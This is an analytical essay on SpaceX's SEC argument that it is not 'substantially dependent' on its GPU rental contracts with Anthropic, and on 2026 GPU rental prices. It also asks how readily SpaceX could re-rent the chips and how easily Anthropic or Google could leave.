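On 1 June 2026, eleven days before its shares began trading, SpaceX told the SEC that its business was not "substantially dependent" on its agreements with Anthropic. Its reasons were that it could easily find another use for the chips and that either side could end the agreements. This position has allowed SpaceX to keep the contracts private.

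SpaceX had a reasonable case in June that it did not depend on the contracts, but that case has weakened as Anthropic's payments have grown. The right to end the contracts without penalty mostly shows that the income is insecure, and a company can still badly need insecure income.

### The rule on publishing contracts

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must attach its most important contracts to its registration statement, where anyone can read them. This requirement, Item 601(b)(10) of the SEC's Regulation S-K, exempts contracts made in the ordinary course of business, such as an airline's fuel orders.

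Four kinds of ordinary contract lose the exemption. SpaceX's argument with the regulator was about one of them, a contract on which the business is "substantially dependent". The rule gives the example of "continuing contracts to sell the major part of registrant's products or services" but sets no percentage. A very valuable contract can therefore stay private.

The same test largely decides whether SpaceX has to notify the SEC promptly of changes to its compute contracts. By SpaceX's reasoning, it wouldn't have to file a notice even if Anthropic announced in January that it was leaving. Nasdaq, where SpaceX's shares trade, separately requires companies to disclose important news promptly.

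### The question and the answer

The SEC's staff examined SpaceX's registration closely, over four rounds of review. *Post-mortem* (Usvyatsky and McKenna, 2026) reports 56 comments in the staff's first letter, compared with an average of 22 in a sample of 50 recent share offerings.

On 29 May, nine days after SpaceX published Anthropic's fee of $1.25 billion a month, the regulator's staff noted the fee and wrote, "Please tell us what consideration you gave to filing this agreement." In the letter, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, they also described the fee as one of the revisions SpaceX had made in response to an earlier comment. SpaceX may therefore have disclosed the price partly because the regulator had pressed it.

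SpaceX's lawyers replied on the next working day that the agreements were ordinary business and that none of the four exceptions applied. They argued that SpaceX did not depend on the agreements because, if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" given the shortage of computing power, or SpaceX could use it for its own models. They also called the 90-day exit "inconsistent with the substantial dependence requirement", as Cape Fear Advisors report.

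SpaceX's registration took effect on 11 June with the agreements still unpublished, according to The Primer Desk (2026). That suggests the SEC staff accepted SpaceX's argument or decided not to pursue it. But the SEC doesn't certify a company's disclosures when it lets a registration take effect, and the company remains responsible for them. Investors who bought in the offering couldn't read the exchange beforehand, because the SEC released the letters only on 13 July.

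SpaceX's reply to regulators covered only the Anthropic contract, because SpaceX didn't sign with Google until 5 June. The rule applies to each contract separately, and SpaceX would find it easier to show that it does not depend on the Google contract, which supplied less than 10% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter.

The Anthropic agreements can be considered ordinary business even though renting out GPUs was new to SpaceX. The company had signed with Anthropic only four weeks before the reply, and The Next Web described GPU rental as a business SpaceX "barely had a year ago". The exemption depends on the kind of business a company is in, and has no minimum number of years. Renting out computing power is ordinary for a company that runs large data centers, as SpaceX had done since it bought xAI.

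### Whether SpaceX could easily redeploy the chips

A seller that can quickly replace a customer at a similar price doesn't depend on that customer. If SpaceX could replace Anthropic this way, it would have a good answer to the regulator even if Anthropic accounted for most of its sales.

Four days after the reply, SpaceX disclosed the Google contract. It was the company's second with an AI competitor "in a matter of weeks", according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Google agreed to pay more than twice as much per chip as Anthropic, which gave SpaceX good reason to think that demand was strong.

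Google's contract doesn't show that SpaceX could easily have replaced Anthropic. Google wanted about 110,000 GPUs, a third of the number Anthropic was renting, and SpaceX probably hadn't installed them yet. The chips Anthropic was renting included older models, which Google might not have wanted at that price.

Using the chips for Grok would replace even less of the income. In the first quarter of 2026, before Anthropic paid anything, SpaceX's AI division earned $475 million from everything except advertising, according to results SpaceX (2026) published in August. Anthropic's original fee was $3.75 billion a quarter, about eight times as much. SpaceX could use the chips for its own models within days, but it would still lose nearly all the rent, at least until many more people paid to use those models.

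The claim also described the market on only one day. Anthropic couldn't leave until early November under the June terms, and can't leave until at least April 2027 under the present ones. The claim depends on how scarce computing power is when Anthropic can leave, and a shortage in June 2026 is only weak evidence of that. Rental prices in November, which the next section covers, are a better guide.

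By late October Musk was predicting that most of the 200 or more "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs, would fail or merge, 杨 reports. Musk also wrote that lenders had almost stopped financing companies with no substantial income outside AI data centers. Fewer competitors could make it easier for SpaceX to find tenants. But lenders are presumably pulling back because they doubt that the rent will cover the cost of the chips. Their doubt is a reason to question whether SpaceX can count on a shortage of computing power for years.

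### Whether a free exit rules out dependence

SpaceX's second reason sounds odd at first. A bakery that sells most of its bread to one hotel needs the hotel's money just as much if the hotel can cancel at any time, and the bakery is less secure because of it.

SpaceX could also end the contracts, which strengthens its case. Its lawyers wrote that it had negotiated for the termination right because it wanted flexibility, and Musk had said publicly that SpaceX had asked for the short term. If so, SpaceX chose not to seek the longer commitment that a company would normally want from a customer it couldn't survive without.

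The wording of the rule also helps SpaceX, because the test is whether the business depends on a *contract*, and a contract that promises only a few months of income gives it little to depend on. Beyond those months, SpaceX relies on Anthropic continuing to want the chips, and investors could not learn from a published contract whether it will. SpaceX had also disclosed the customer's name, the monthly fee and the exit terms. Investors would have learned more from the full text, but the rule lets a company black out immaterial terms that it treats as confidential.

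SpaceX already had a business before Anthropic paid it any rent, with revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026 the division that runs Starlink made an operating profit of $1.19 billion, although the company as a whole lost money. Musk made a similar argument in October, when he said that Starlink and rocket launches set SpaceX apart from the neoclouds.

Still, the second reason is too broad. By that logic, a company could sell everything it makes to one buyer and never count as dependent, as long as both sides could leave on 90 days' notice. That would largely negate the rule's own example of selling "the major part" of a company's products. SpaceX also treated the two companies' rights to leave as a single point, though only its own right is some evidence that it didn't need Anthropic.

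The exit wasn't even available on the day SpaceX relied on it, because the initial three months hadn't passed.

The two reasons also tend to fail together. While computing power is scarce, Anthropic will probably want to stay, and SpaceX could replace it if it left. If the shortage ends, Anthropic can get chips more cheaply elsewhere, and SpaceX will struggle to redeploy its own chips to another customer. Anthropic might leave during a shortage anyway, because of a quarrel with Musk or because its own data centers had opened, but a fall in demand is the most likely reason for a customer to leave early.

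How much SpaceX needs the money depends partly on what it has spent. In the second quarter it put $15.8 billion into its AI division, about twice the whole company's revenue. The Primer Desk points out that SpaceX is financing this spending with commitments it can't cancel, while its customers can cancel theirs. SpaceX may well survive losing Anthropic as a customer, but it would be hard to call the income optional.

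### Whether the contracts were too important to keep private

Another objection, from Cape Fear Advisors, is that SpaceX couldn't present the contracts as central when it was selling shares and then treat them as ordinary business. They point out that Anthropic's $15 billion a year is equal to 80% of SpaceX's total revenue in 2025.

SpaceX used the rental business to attract investors. Its *Free Writing Prospectus* (2026), published on 4 June, three days after its reply to the SEC, listed "selling compute" as part of its growth strategy and put AI at $26.5 trillion of the $28.5 trillion market it hoped to serve. Cape Fear Advisors note that the prospectus also gave Anthropic's monthly fee and the contract's end date of May 2029.

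But importance and dependence are different things under the rule. SpaceX could tell investors that renting out chips was vital to its future and still believe that it could replace any one customer. The 80% figure also leaves Anthropic's payments out of the total. If they are added to SpaceX's 2025 revenue, Anthropic's share is about 45%, which is very large for one customer but isn't clearly "the major part" of SpaceX's sales.

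### What two accounting rules show

Even without seeing the contracts, investors get some information from SpaceX's accounts. The rule behind "Customer B" requires a company to disclose any customer that supplies 10% or more of its revenue and to say which division earned the money. Businesses under common control count as one customer, as do all the agencies of one government.

A disclosure under the 10% rule shows how much a customer has already paid, but not how long it has to keep paying. SpaceX could therefore report that Customer B supplied a third of its revenue without mentioning when that customer might leave.

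A second rule requires companies to report their *remaining performance obligations*, the revenue they have contracted for but not yet earned. They generally leave out any period that either side can cancel without a substantial penalty, so for a contract like Anthropic's, the figure is close to the committed revenue.

SpaceX took the same approach when it reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" for the cloud agreements it signed in the second quarter. In a note to its August results, it defined the term to exclude any future period "cancellable either by us or the customer".

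The $14.1 billion includes about $1.6 billion of revenue that SpaceX had already booked, which left $12.5 billion still to come at the end of June. SpaceX's total backlog was then $47.5 billion, according to its results. If SpaceX calculated both figures in the same way, the cloud agreements made up about a quarter of the backlog.

SpaceX told the SEC that the agreements did not bind either party for long and, consistent with that, did not count the later years as contracted sales. But a reader who looks only at the backlog could badly underestimate how much SpaceX relies on Anthropic, because the backlog from Anthropic will shrink as the non-cancelable periods run out, even if Anthropic keeps paying the full fee every month.

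### What changed after June

SpaceX's answer to regulators was about a contract worth $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic's fee is now due to rise to about two and a half times that, and neither side can give notice before January 2027. This longer wait weakens the argument that being able to end the contract freely means SpaceX does not depend on it. Gerut reports that SpaceX's AI revenue also passed Starlink's in the third quarter, so the rental business is now part of the company's largest division.

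SpaceX has published less about Anthropic as Anthropic's payments have grown. SpaceX did not name Anthropic in any filing between the June prospectus and the end of October, according to Cape Fear Advisors. In that time, SpaceX did notify the SEC of other major agreements, including its purchase of Cursor. SpaceX investors have to read Anthropic's filings to find the current terms.

| | SpaceX's quarterly reports, August and October | Anthropic's S-1, October |
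|---|---|---|
| Name of the other company | "Customer B" | SpaceX.AI LLC |
| Monthly fee | Not given | About $3.1 billion from December |
| Total value | Not given for this customer | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Initial period | "Generally, a number of months" | Ends in January and March 2027 |
| Full length | "Typically three years" | Into 2029 |

The gap doesn't mean that SpaceX broke a rule. If the agreements are ordinary business, SpaceX doesn't have to publish them or announce each amendment, and its general description of the exit is still accurate. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares, and its investors needed to know about such a large bill. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic went further in an amended S-1 on 2 November, putting its conditional or terminable computing arrangements at $213.8 billion.

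SpaceX will soon have to consider the question again, because companies must also attach their important contracts to their regular reports. The cover of SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter classes the company as a "non-accelerated filer", which gives it 90 days after the end of the year to file its annual report. That report is due by 31 March 2027, and the last of Anthropic's non-cancelable periods ends the same month.

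## Whether SpaceX could rent the chips to someone else

SpaceX could probably find other tenants for most of the chips it rents to Anthropic and Google. At late November 2026 market prices, those tenants might pay about as much. But neither company's main contract can end before April 2027, and rents for the newest chips have already fallen from their peak. It is also hard to predict how prices would respond if SpaceX put several hundred thousand chips on the market at once.

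In June SpaceX told regulators that it could easily redeploy the chips. The first real test of that claim came in November, when SpaceX began looking for a new customer to rent about 50,000 of them.

### How the rental market works

Rental companies quote prices per GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. A month averages 730 hours, so a customer who rents 1,000 chips at $5 per GPU-hour pays $3.65 million a month.

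The rental price depends partly on the terms. On-demand customers can start and stop at will, interruptible customers pay less but may lose the chips at any moment, and others reserve chips for months or years. A long commitment normally earns a discount, but in April the data company Silicon Data found that some buyers were paying more than the current rate to secure chips for later, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

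These differences make prices hard to compare. On 1 December S&P Global, the financial data company, began publishing 16 daily price assessments for four Nvidia chips, as it already does for oil and gas, according to *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品* (吳, 2026). Asking prices can also be well above what customers pay. In mid-October the typical advertised rate for an H100 was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual deals was $2.74, according to *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026).

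Newer chips rent for more because they do more work in an hour. The September prices below come from Ornn, which tracks actual rental deals, as reported in 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The November prices are from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) and may not come from the same index.

| Chip | Price per GPU-hour, 7 September | Price per GPU-hour, 28 November | Change |
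|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (older) | $3.28 | $2.95 | −10% |
| H200 (older) | $4.56 | $6.88 | +51% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | $6.75 | $9.52 | +41% |
| B300 (Blackwell) | n/a | $10.85 | n/a |

The size of the order matters too, and renting more chips doesn't always lower the price per chip. The chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, so a company can't piece together the same capacity from small lots in different cities. For this reason, ARPU, a business newsletter, argues that computing power isn't interchangeable. Large blocks that are available soon are especially scarce. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, puts their price at up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt.

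### Why rents had risen

Demand for AI grew faster than the supply of chips. GPUs were very hard to rent in early 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026) reports that Anthropic was so short of chips that it counted use during the US morning more heavily against subscribers' limits.

The shortage also raised the rent on older chips, which normally falls as better ones arrive. Rent on the H100, released in 2022, rose 22% in the month to 7 September because companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips took H100s, 정 writes.

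AI companies could afford these rents because they earned far more from the chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI or Anthropic can make over $100 billion a year by selling access to their models running on one gigawatt of GB300s, a recent Blackwell chip. It estimates that renting that gigawatt costs about $12 billion a year at $3 per GPU-hour. At the $11.46 per GPU-hour Google agreed to pay, the rent would be about $46 billion, still less than half the income.

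### What Anthropic and Google pay per chip

Neither contract states a price per GPU-hour, but the monthly fee and the number of chips give an average:

- Anthropic, June terms: $1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = $5.27
- Google: $920 million ÷ (110,000 GPUs × 730 hours) = $11.46

The accuracy of these averages depends on the chip counts. In May, before SpaceX published the 325,000 figure, Harmon (2026) used the 220,000 GPUs in the older Colossus site and got an average of $7.78 for Anthropic. Anthropic's current average is unknown because nobody has published how many chips it will get for $3.1 billion a month.

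The mix of chips explains part of the gap between the two customers. Colossus holds about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, according to an analysis by YK Research, which is a weak source, though its numbers add up to the known total. The other 105,000 or so of Anthropic's chips were at Colossus II, which probably runs on Blackwells. Anthropic was therefore renting about 200,000 older chips and 125,000 newer ones. At the September prices in the table, using the B200 price for every Blackwell, that mix would rent for an average of $4.81, a little less than Anthropic's $5.27.

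Google's chips are probably all Blackwells, since $11.46 an hour would be an extraordinarily high price for anything older. But if Anthropic had also paid $11.46 for its Blackwells, its H100s and H200s would have cost only $1.40 an hour, less than half the September rent for an H100. If Anthropic instead paid September's market rates for the older chips, it paid about $7.94 an hour for its Blackwells. So Anthropic's mix of older and newer chips probably accounts for a little under half of the difference between its $5.27 and Google's $11.46.

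Google also paid far more than the going rate for a Blackwell. Ornn's B200 price peaked at $6.11 on 30 May, six days before Google signed, according to TechNews 科技新報's *輝達 B200 租賃報價回落 Kalshi 交易員：難回前高* (2026). Google may have been getting newer models than the B200, and it was certainly getting a very large block of chips within months. Anthropic had signed a month earlier for the whole of a site that SpaceX was having trouble using, and that trouble would have weakened SpaceX's bargaining position.

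### SpaceX's price cut and the returned H200s

On 24 November, SemiAnalysis told clients that it was "starting to see signs of a broader pricing cooldown" in Nvidia chips. Its main evidence came from SpaceX, which had reportedly cut rents on Blackwell chips by up to about 35% and was re-renting H200 chips returned by Anthropic at low prices. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* reported the findings on 26 November, so later articles that date the news to December are mistaken.

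SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwells by 20% to 35%, from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12. Small customers used to pay more than Anthropic and Google, and now pay about the same. Google's average of $11.46 is within the new range, which suggests the calculation above is about right.

SemiAnalysis also found that Anthropic will not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. SpaceX is offering them to other customers from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour. If the reported split of Colossus is accurate, these are all of the site's H200s.

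Ornn's index shows that rents fell across the market. By 24 November the H200 rented for $6.53, down 16% from its November high, according to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026). The B200 had fallen about 9% from its high, and the B300 24% since mid-October. SpaceX's price cut was similar in size to the fall in B300 rents.

SpaceX's asking price for the H200s is about 23% below the market:

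- At $5: 50,000 × 730 × $5 = about $182 million a month
- At $6.53: 50,000 × 730 × $6.53 = about $238 million a month

The discount costs SpaceX $56 million a month compared with the market price, but may cost little or nothing compared with what Anthropic has been paying. Anthropic's average of $5.27 in June included Blackwells, which rent for more than H200s, so Anthropic probably paid less than $5.27 for each H200. H200s rented for less than $5 in early September. If SpaceX finds a tenant at $5, it will replace roughly all of this part of Anthropic's rent.

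According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX moved early because most of its leases are short and many new Nvidia chips arrive in 2027. The low price therefore looks like caution, since SpaceX may prefer a certain $5 now to a possible $6.53 in the spring. The price could also mean few customers want 50,000 H200s at once.

All these articles rely on one note that SemiAnalysis has not made public. SemiAnalysis helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it is well placed to know what SpaceX charges. On 28 November, Musk explained why rents for small clusters were falling, which in effect confirmed the price cut. Neither company has confirmed that Anthropic is returning the H200s, and Anthropic's reason is unknown.

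### How the return fits Anthropic's contracts

SpaceX is already offering the H200s for early 2027, which is puzzling because Anthropic's June contract covered all of Colossus until May 2029. Even if Anthropic used the 90-day exit as early as it could, it would still have the chips until April 2027.

Several explanations could reconcile the dates. The two companies amended their agreements several times between May and October, and they may have moved the H200s to a separate lease that ends around the new year. The word "renew" suggests this, since a customer doesn't need to renew a contract that runs to 2029. SpaceX may also have agreed to take the H200s back early, perhaps because Anthropic was renting so many newer chips. Or "early 2027" may loosely mean April.

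Another possibility is that Anthropic can give its 90 days' notice before the non-cancelable period ends, which the filings don't completely rule out. Notice on 24 November would then free the chips on 22 February. But giving notice normally ends a whole agreement, and SemiAnalysis describes the return of only one cluster.

A separate lease or an early release seems most likely. In either case, Anthropic has not yet used the 90-day exit from its main agreements. Even at the full market price, the H200s would account for less than 8% of its $3.1 billion bill.

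### Reasons to expect lower rents

A new tenant for Anthropic's or Google's remaining chips would pay the prices of spring 2027 or later, and supply will have grown by then. In June the bank JPMorgan estimated that manufacturers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026 and 10.1 million in 2025, Parekh reports. Shipments would therefore grow 43% in 2027, less than the 61% in 2026, when rents rose anyway. But the number of chips understates the growth in computing power, because each generation is much faster. SemiAnalysis estimates that Blackwells now produce up to 30 times as much output per second on advanced models as the older Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) did a year earlier.

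New US rules could add to the supply sooner. They bar Chinese AI companies from using advanced chips remotely through data centers in Southeast Asia, and SemiAnalysis expects some of those chips to go to the United States instead. Nvidia has already told its partners to hold back server shipments to four countries in the region, according to EconoTimes. The redirected chips would probably be a one-time boost to US supply, but they could arrive just as Anthropic's non-cancelable periods end.

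Some customers may also have rented more servers than they need. Brokers told the website The Information that AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to (*Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*). Those startups compete directly with SpaceX for small customers.

SpaceX will also add to the supply. It expects to have 2.5 to 3 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2026 and plans to add about 10 more in 2027, according to 凤凰网. If it does, it will need to find tenants for much of that new capacity as well as replacements for any customer that leaves.

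### Reasons to expect rents to hold

Parekh calculates that even after the falls in November, B200 rents were up 48% since late August. Over the same period, Anthropic's prices per token, the small unit of text that AI companies charge for, fell by 49%. If AI companies will pay more for chips while charging less per token, their customers must be using many more tokens.

Rents also recovered a little after SemiAnalysis sent its note. In the week to 28 November, rent for the H200 rose 14.7% and for the B200 4.7%, while rent for the B300 fell another 5.7%, according to EconoTimes. One week means little in such a volatile market, but these changes don't look like the start of a collapse. Forecasts of falling rents have been wrong before. In June, traders on the prediction market Kalshi doubted that the B200's rent would return to its May peak of $6.11, according to TechNews 科技新報. By 28 November,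 it was more than 50% above that peak.

Musk says rents are rising for large, complete clusters built for training and falling for clusters of fewer than about 5,000 GPUs. He also says SpaceX's average rent per GPU is going up.

Musk's claim fits the price cut, which applied only to small clusters. It fits the H200s less well, because SpaceX is offering a cluster of 50,000, ten times his threshold, for less than the market price. He may be right about large blocks of Blackwells but wrong about older chips, which are less useful for training the largest models.

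Musk also says his two biggest customers want more computing power. When Anthropic executives told financial analysts in November that the SpaceX leases would end by mid-2027, Musk first replied that he would be happy to have the chips back. A few days later, he wrote that Anthropic had told him it would very likely keep renting and wanted far more capacity. On 28 November, he added that Google was interested in renting more.

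Musk has an obvious interest in saying so, and neither company has confirmed it. Popa could not establish whether Google and SpaceX were in talks. Google's interest is plausible, since it accepted a very high price in June, but more demand from Google would help SpaceX only if Google wanted the type of chip that Anthropic gave up. The claim about Anthropic conflicts with what Anthropic's executives told analysts, though not necessarily with the return of the H200s, because a company can hand back old chips and rent more new ones. The executives had less reason than Musk to exaggerate how long the leases would last, although a customer that may soon renegotiate its rent benefits from seeming ready to leave.

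### How much of the rent other tenants could replace

If Anthropic left, SpaceX would have to find new renters for two groups of chips. The first is the 325,000 GPUs in the June contract. The table shows their value at September and November market prices, again using the reported split of Colossus and the B200 price for all the Blackwells.

| Chips | Monthly rent at September prices | Monthly rent at November prices |
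|---|---|---|
| 150,000 H100s | $359 million | $323 million |
| 50,000 H200s | $166 million | $251 million |
| 125,000 Blackwells | $616 million | $869 million |
| Total | $1.14 billion | $1.44 billion |

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion for these chips. Renting them to others would have earned SpaceX about 9% less than that at September's prices and about 15% more at November's.

The second group is whatever chips Anthropic has added since June for another $1.85 billion a month. If they are all Blackwells rented at $10–12 an hour each, there are between 211,000 and 253,000 of them. At the November prices for B200s and B300s, they would bring in between $1.5 billion and $2 billion a month. So in theory, SpaceX could replace nearly all of Anthropic's $3.1 billion a month.

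The chips Google rents would be slightly harder to rent to someone else at the same price. They would bring in $764 million a month if they are B200s and $871 million if they are B300s, compared with the $920 million in the contract.

These estimates are weak because they assume SpaceX could find new renters for the more than half a million chips that Anthropic alone rents without lowering the price. Renting them out in clusters of 5,000 would require more than 100 new tenants, in the part of the market where Musk says rents are falling. SpaceX would therefore need a few very large customers, but not many companies can pay a billion dollars a month for computing power. Several of those that can, including Google, are also building their own data centers.

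Colossus may also suit fewer tenants than its size suggests. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centers. In a large training run, the slowest chips hold up the rest. This matters much less for running finished models, because different groups of chips can answer different users' requests. So SpaceX would probably have to look for a customer with a popular AI service, or divide the site among several smaller customers.

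SpaceX already rents chips to other customers, but most are much smaller than Anthropic. Reflection AI pays $150 million a month, so SpaceX would need about 20 more customers of that size to replace Anthropic. It would need slightly more than one just to replace the revenue from the H200s at $5 per chip-hour. An unnamed customer agreed in September to pay $1.11 billion a month, which would be far better evidence of demand unless that customer is Anthropic.

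SpaceX would at least have 90 days' warning, and it began marketing the H200s before Anthropic had stopped using them. Three months might be enough to rent out a cluster of 50,000 chips again, but it is a short time to find customers for ten times as many, particularly if Anthropic leaves because computing power has become cheaper everywhere.

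## How easily Anthropic and Google could leave

Google could probably leave SpaceX in the spring of 2027 without much trouble, because it rents a fairly small number of chips and runs enormous data centers of its own. Anthropic would find it much harder, because about half of its compute spending now seems to go to SpaceX and much of the capacity it has ordered elsewhere won't arrive until after its first chance to leave. But Anthropic has told investors that it wants to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term supply. How soon it can do so depends mainly on how fast demand for Claude grows.

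### How much Anthropic relies on SpaceX

Anthropic first rented SpaceX's chips mainly to run Claude for its users, who were using it more for coding and security analysis, according to Verdict. Serving users is easier to move than training. Anthropic can send a few users' requests to another site, check the results and then send more, but it would have to stop a training run to move it.

Anthropic's accounts show that it spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic doesn't name the supplier, but Cape Fear Advisors point out that the $5.0 billion nearly matches what SpaceX booked from Customer B, which is almost certainly Anthropic. SpaceX therefore probably supplied nearly all of the short-term compute and accounted for about 51% of the total cost. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's computing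 power was smaller, because Anthropic pays "significantly more" for short-term compute than for comparable capacity under multi-year contracts.

SpaceX's share of Anthropic's compute spending could still rise. At the full fee, Anthropic will pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute in the third quarter. If its other compute spending stayed at about $4.9 billion a quarter, SpaceX's share would be 66% in early 2027. If the other spending rose to $11.5 billion, the quarterly average that Cape Fear Advisors' figures imply for the year to September 2027, SpaceX's share would be 45%.

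Anthropic describes its reliance on suppliers as a serious risk in its prospectus, warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs" and use what they learn about its business to compete with it, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If Anthropic left SpaceX, which is also a competitor, it would rely more heavily on these three. To address this risk, Anthropic has a program called Anthropic Direct, in which partners build and run data centers and Anthropic leases the chips inside them. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

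### What Anthropic has ordered elsewhere

By 2 November, Anthropic had committed about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic must pay at least $276.2 billion of this to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their capacity.

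The table lists the main alternatives to SpaceX. The sizes for Amazon and Google are the least certain. They come from InterCapital and a blog post, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), and the two sources give different sizes for Google.

| Supplier | Capacity | Delivery | Minimum payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts | From 2026 | $110.0 billion through April 2036 |
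| Google, with Broadcom | 3.5 to 5 gigawatts | 2027 to 2031 | $121.3 billion to Google through July 2033 |
| Microsoft | n/a | n/a | $44.9 billion through May 2033 |
| AMD, a chip designer | Up to 2 gigawatts | First gigawatt in the first half of 2027 | n/a |
| TeraWulf | About 401 megawatts | Late 2027 to 2028 | n/a |

The capacity and payment figures come from different documents and may not cover the same agreements. Anthropic also has smaller suppliers. It has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to one of them, the cloud company Akamai, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

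By comparison, Anthropic probably rents about one gigawatt from SpaceX. Colossus supplies about 300 megawatts of that. If the chips Anthropic has added since June are all Blackwells, Anthropic has between 316,000 and 358,000 chips at Colossus II. SemiAnalysis' estimate of the cost of renting a gigawatt implies about 457,000 Blackwells per gigawatt, so the chips at Colossus II would need another 0.7 to 0.8 gigawatts.

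AMD's first gigawatt could therefore replace roughly all the computing power Anthropic rents from SpaceX, if AMD's chips do as much work for the same power. It should arrive around the time Anthropic can leave, between April and June 2027. But the deal depends on AMD and Anthropic meeting pricing, financing and capacity terms, and TeraWulf's site won't open until months later.

Another set of Anthropic's commitments, worth about $213.8 billion, is even less certain because they can still be cancelled or depend on a supplier first getting financing, a building or permits. For example, $34.9 billion of its agreement with the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda can't secure the lease on its site. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027, so almost none of this capacity could help it leave SpaceX that spring.

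An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* also says that Anthropic has more room for error than smaller AI companies because it uses so many suppliers, but that a signed contract doesn't mean a data center has power and permits.

### How Anthropic would move its work

Software is probably the easier part of the move. Programs written for Nvidia's chips need changes to run efficiently on Google's TPUs (tensor processing units), Amazon's Trainium chips or AMD's GPUs, and engineers have to test that a model gives equally good answers at an acceptable speed on each. Anthropic has already done much of this. Forlini reports that it spent years building software that divides its work among all four kinds of chip. A company that had only used Nvidia chips would need far longer to leave.

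Anthropic also needs the new chips running before it gives up the old ones, or Claude's users will face slower service and tighter limits, as they did in the spring of 2026. The safest order is to start the new site, move users' requests over in stages, and only then give SpaceX 90 days' notice. Anthropic would then pay for both sites for at least three months. SpaceX's full fee for three months would be $9.3 billion, though Anthropic could use the extra capacity if it had enough customers.

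To avoid paying twice, Anthropic could give notice three months before it expected the new site to open. If the site opened late, Anthropic would have to ask SpaceX for more time, and SpaceX could charge whatever the shortage allowed.

Anthropic could leave SpaceX in stages because the two companies have at least two agreements that end separately. Anthropic is reportedly already giving up about 50,000 H200 chips. It could keep the newest chips and replace the rest as other suppliers deliver, which would make a gradual reduction more likely than a sudden exit.

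### Whether Anthropic would drop SpaceX first

Cape Fear Advisors argue that SpaceX is the supplier Anthropic would drop first. They compare computing power to an electricity grid, where operators first use the plants with the lowest running costs and turn to expensive ones only when demand is high. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimum payments anyway, so using their chips up to that level costs it little or nothing extra. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), it can end those contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches them. If Anthropic has more capacity than it needs, it can therefore save money by leaving SpaceX but not by leaving the other three.

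Anthropic's plans support this argument. The company told investors that Anthropic Direct would let it use cheaper long-term capacity to "backfill the short-term compute" it buys when demand is high. Its executives also told analysts in November that the SpaceX leases would end by mid-2027.

The argument assumes that Anthropic will have enough other capacity, but growing demand could use up the new supply as well as SpaceX's. Cape Fear Advisors calculated two paths for Anthropic's revenue from October 2026 to September 2027. In the first, revenue keeps growing by 47% a quarter, as it did in the third quarter. In the second, growth keeps slowing as sharply as it did between the second and third quarters, and nearly stops by summer 2027.

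Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter. Applying that ratio to both paths gives a rough idea of whether it could do without SpaceX:

| October 2026 to September 2027, in billions of dollars | Growth keeps slowing | Growth stays at 47% a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 81.7 | 193.6 |
| Compute needed, at 58 cents per dollar | 47.5 | 112.6 |
| Longer-term compute Anthropic has committed to | 45.8 | 45.8 |
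| Gap without SpaceX | 1.7 | 66.8 |

If growth keeps slowing, Anthropic could manage with almost none of SpaceX's capacity. If growth stays at 47%, Anthropic would need all of that capacity, at $37.2 billion a year, and a good deal more from elsewhere.

This comparison is crude. Anthropic's payments in a given year don't exactly match the computing power it receives, and much of the new capacity will arrive late in the period. SpaceX's high prices also raised the third-quarter ratio, so Anthropic would need to spend less if it bought cheaper compute. It could also make its models more efficient. But the gap between the two paths is so wide that growth probably matters more than price differences.

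Recent growth gives some support to each side. Anthropic's revenue rose by $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', and thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter.

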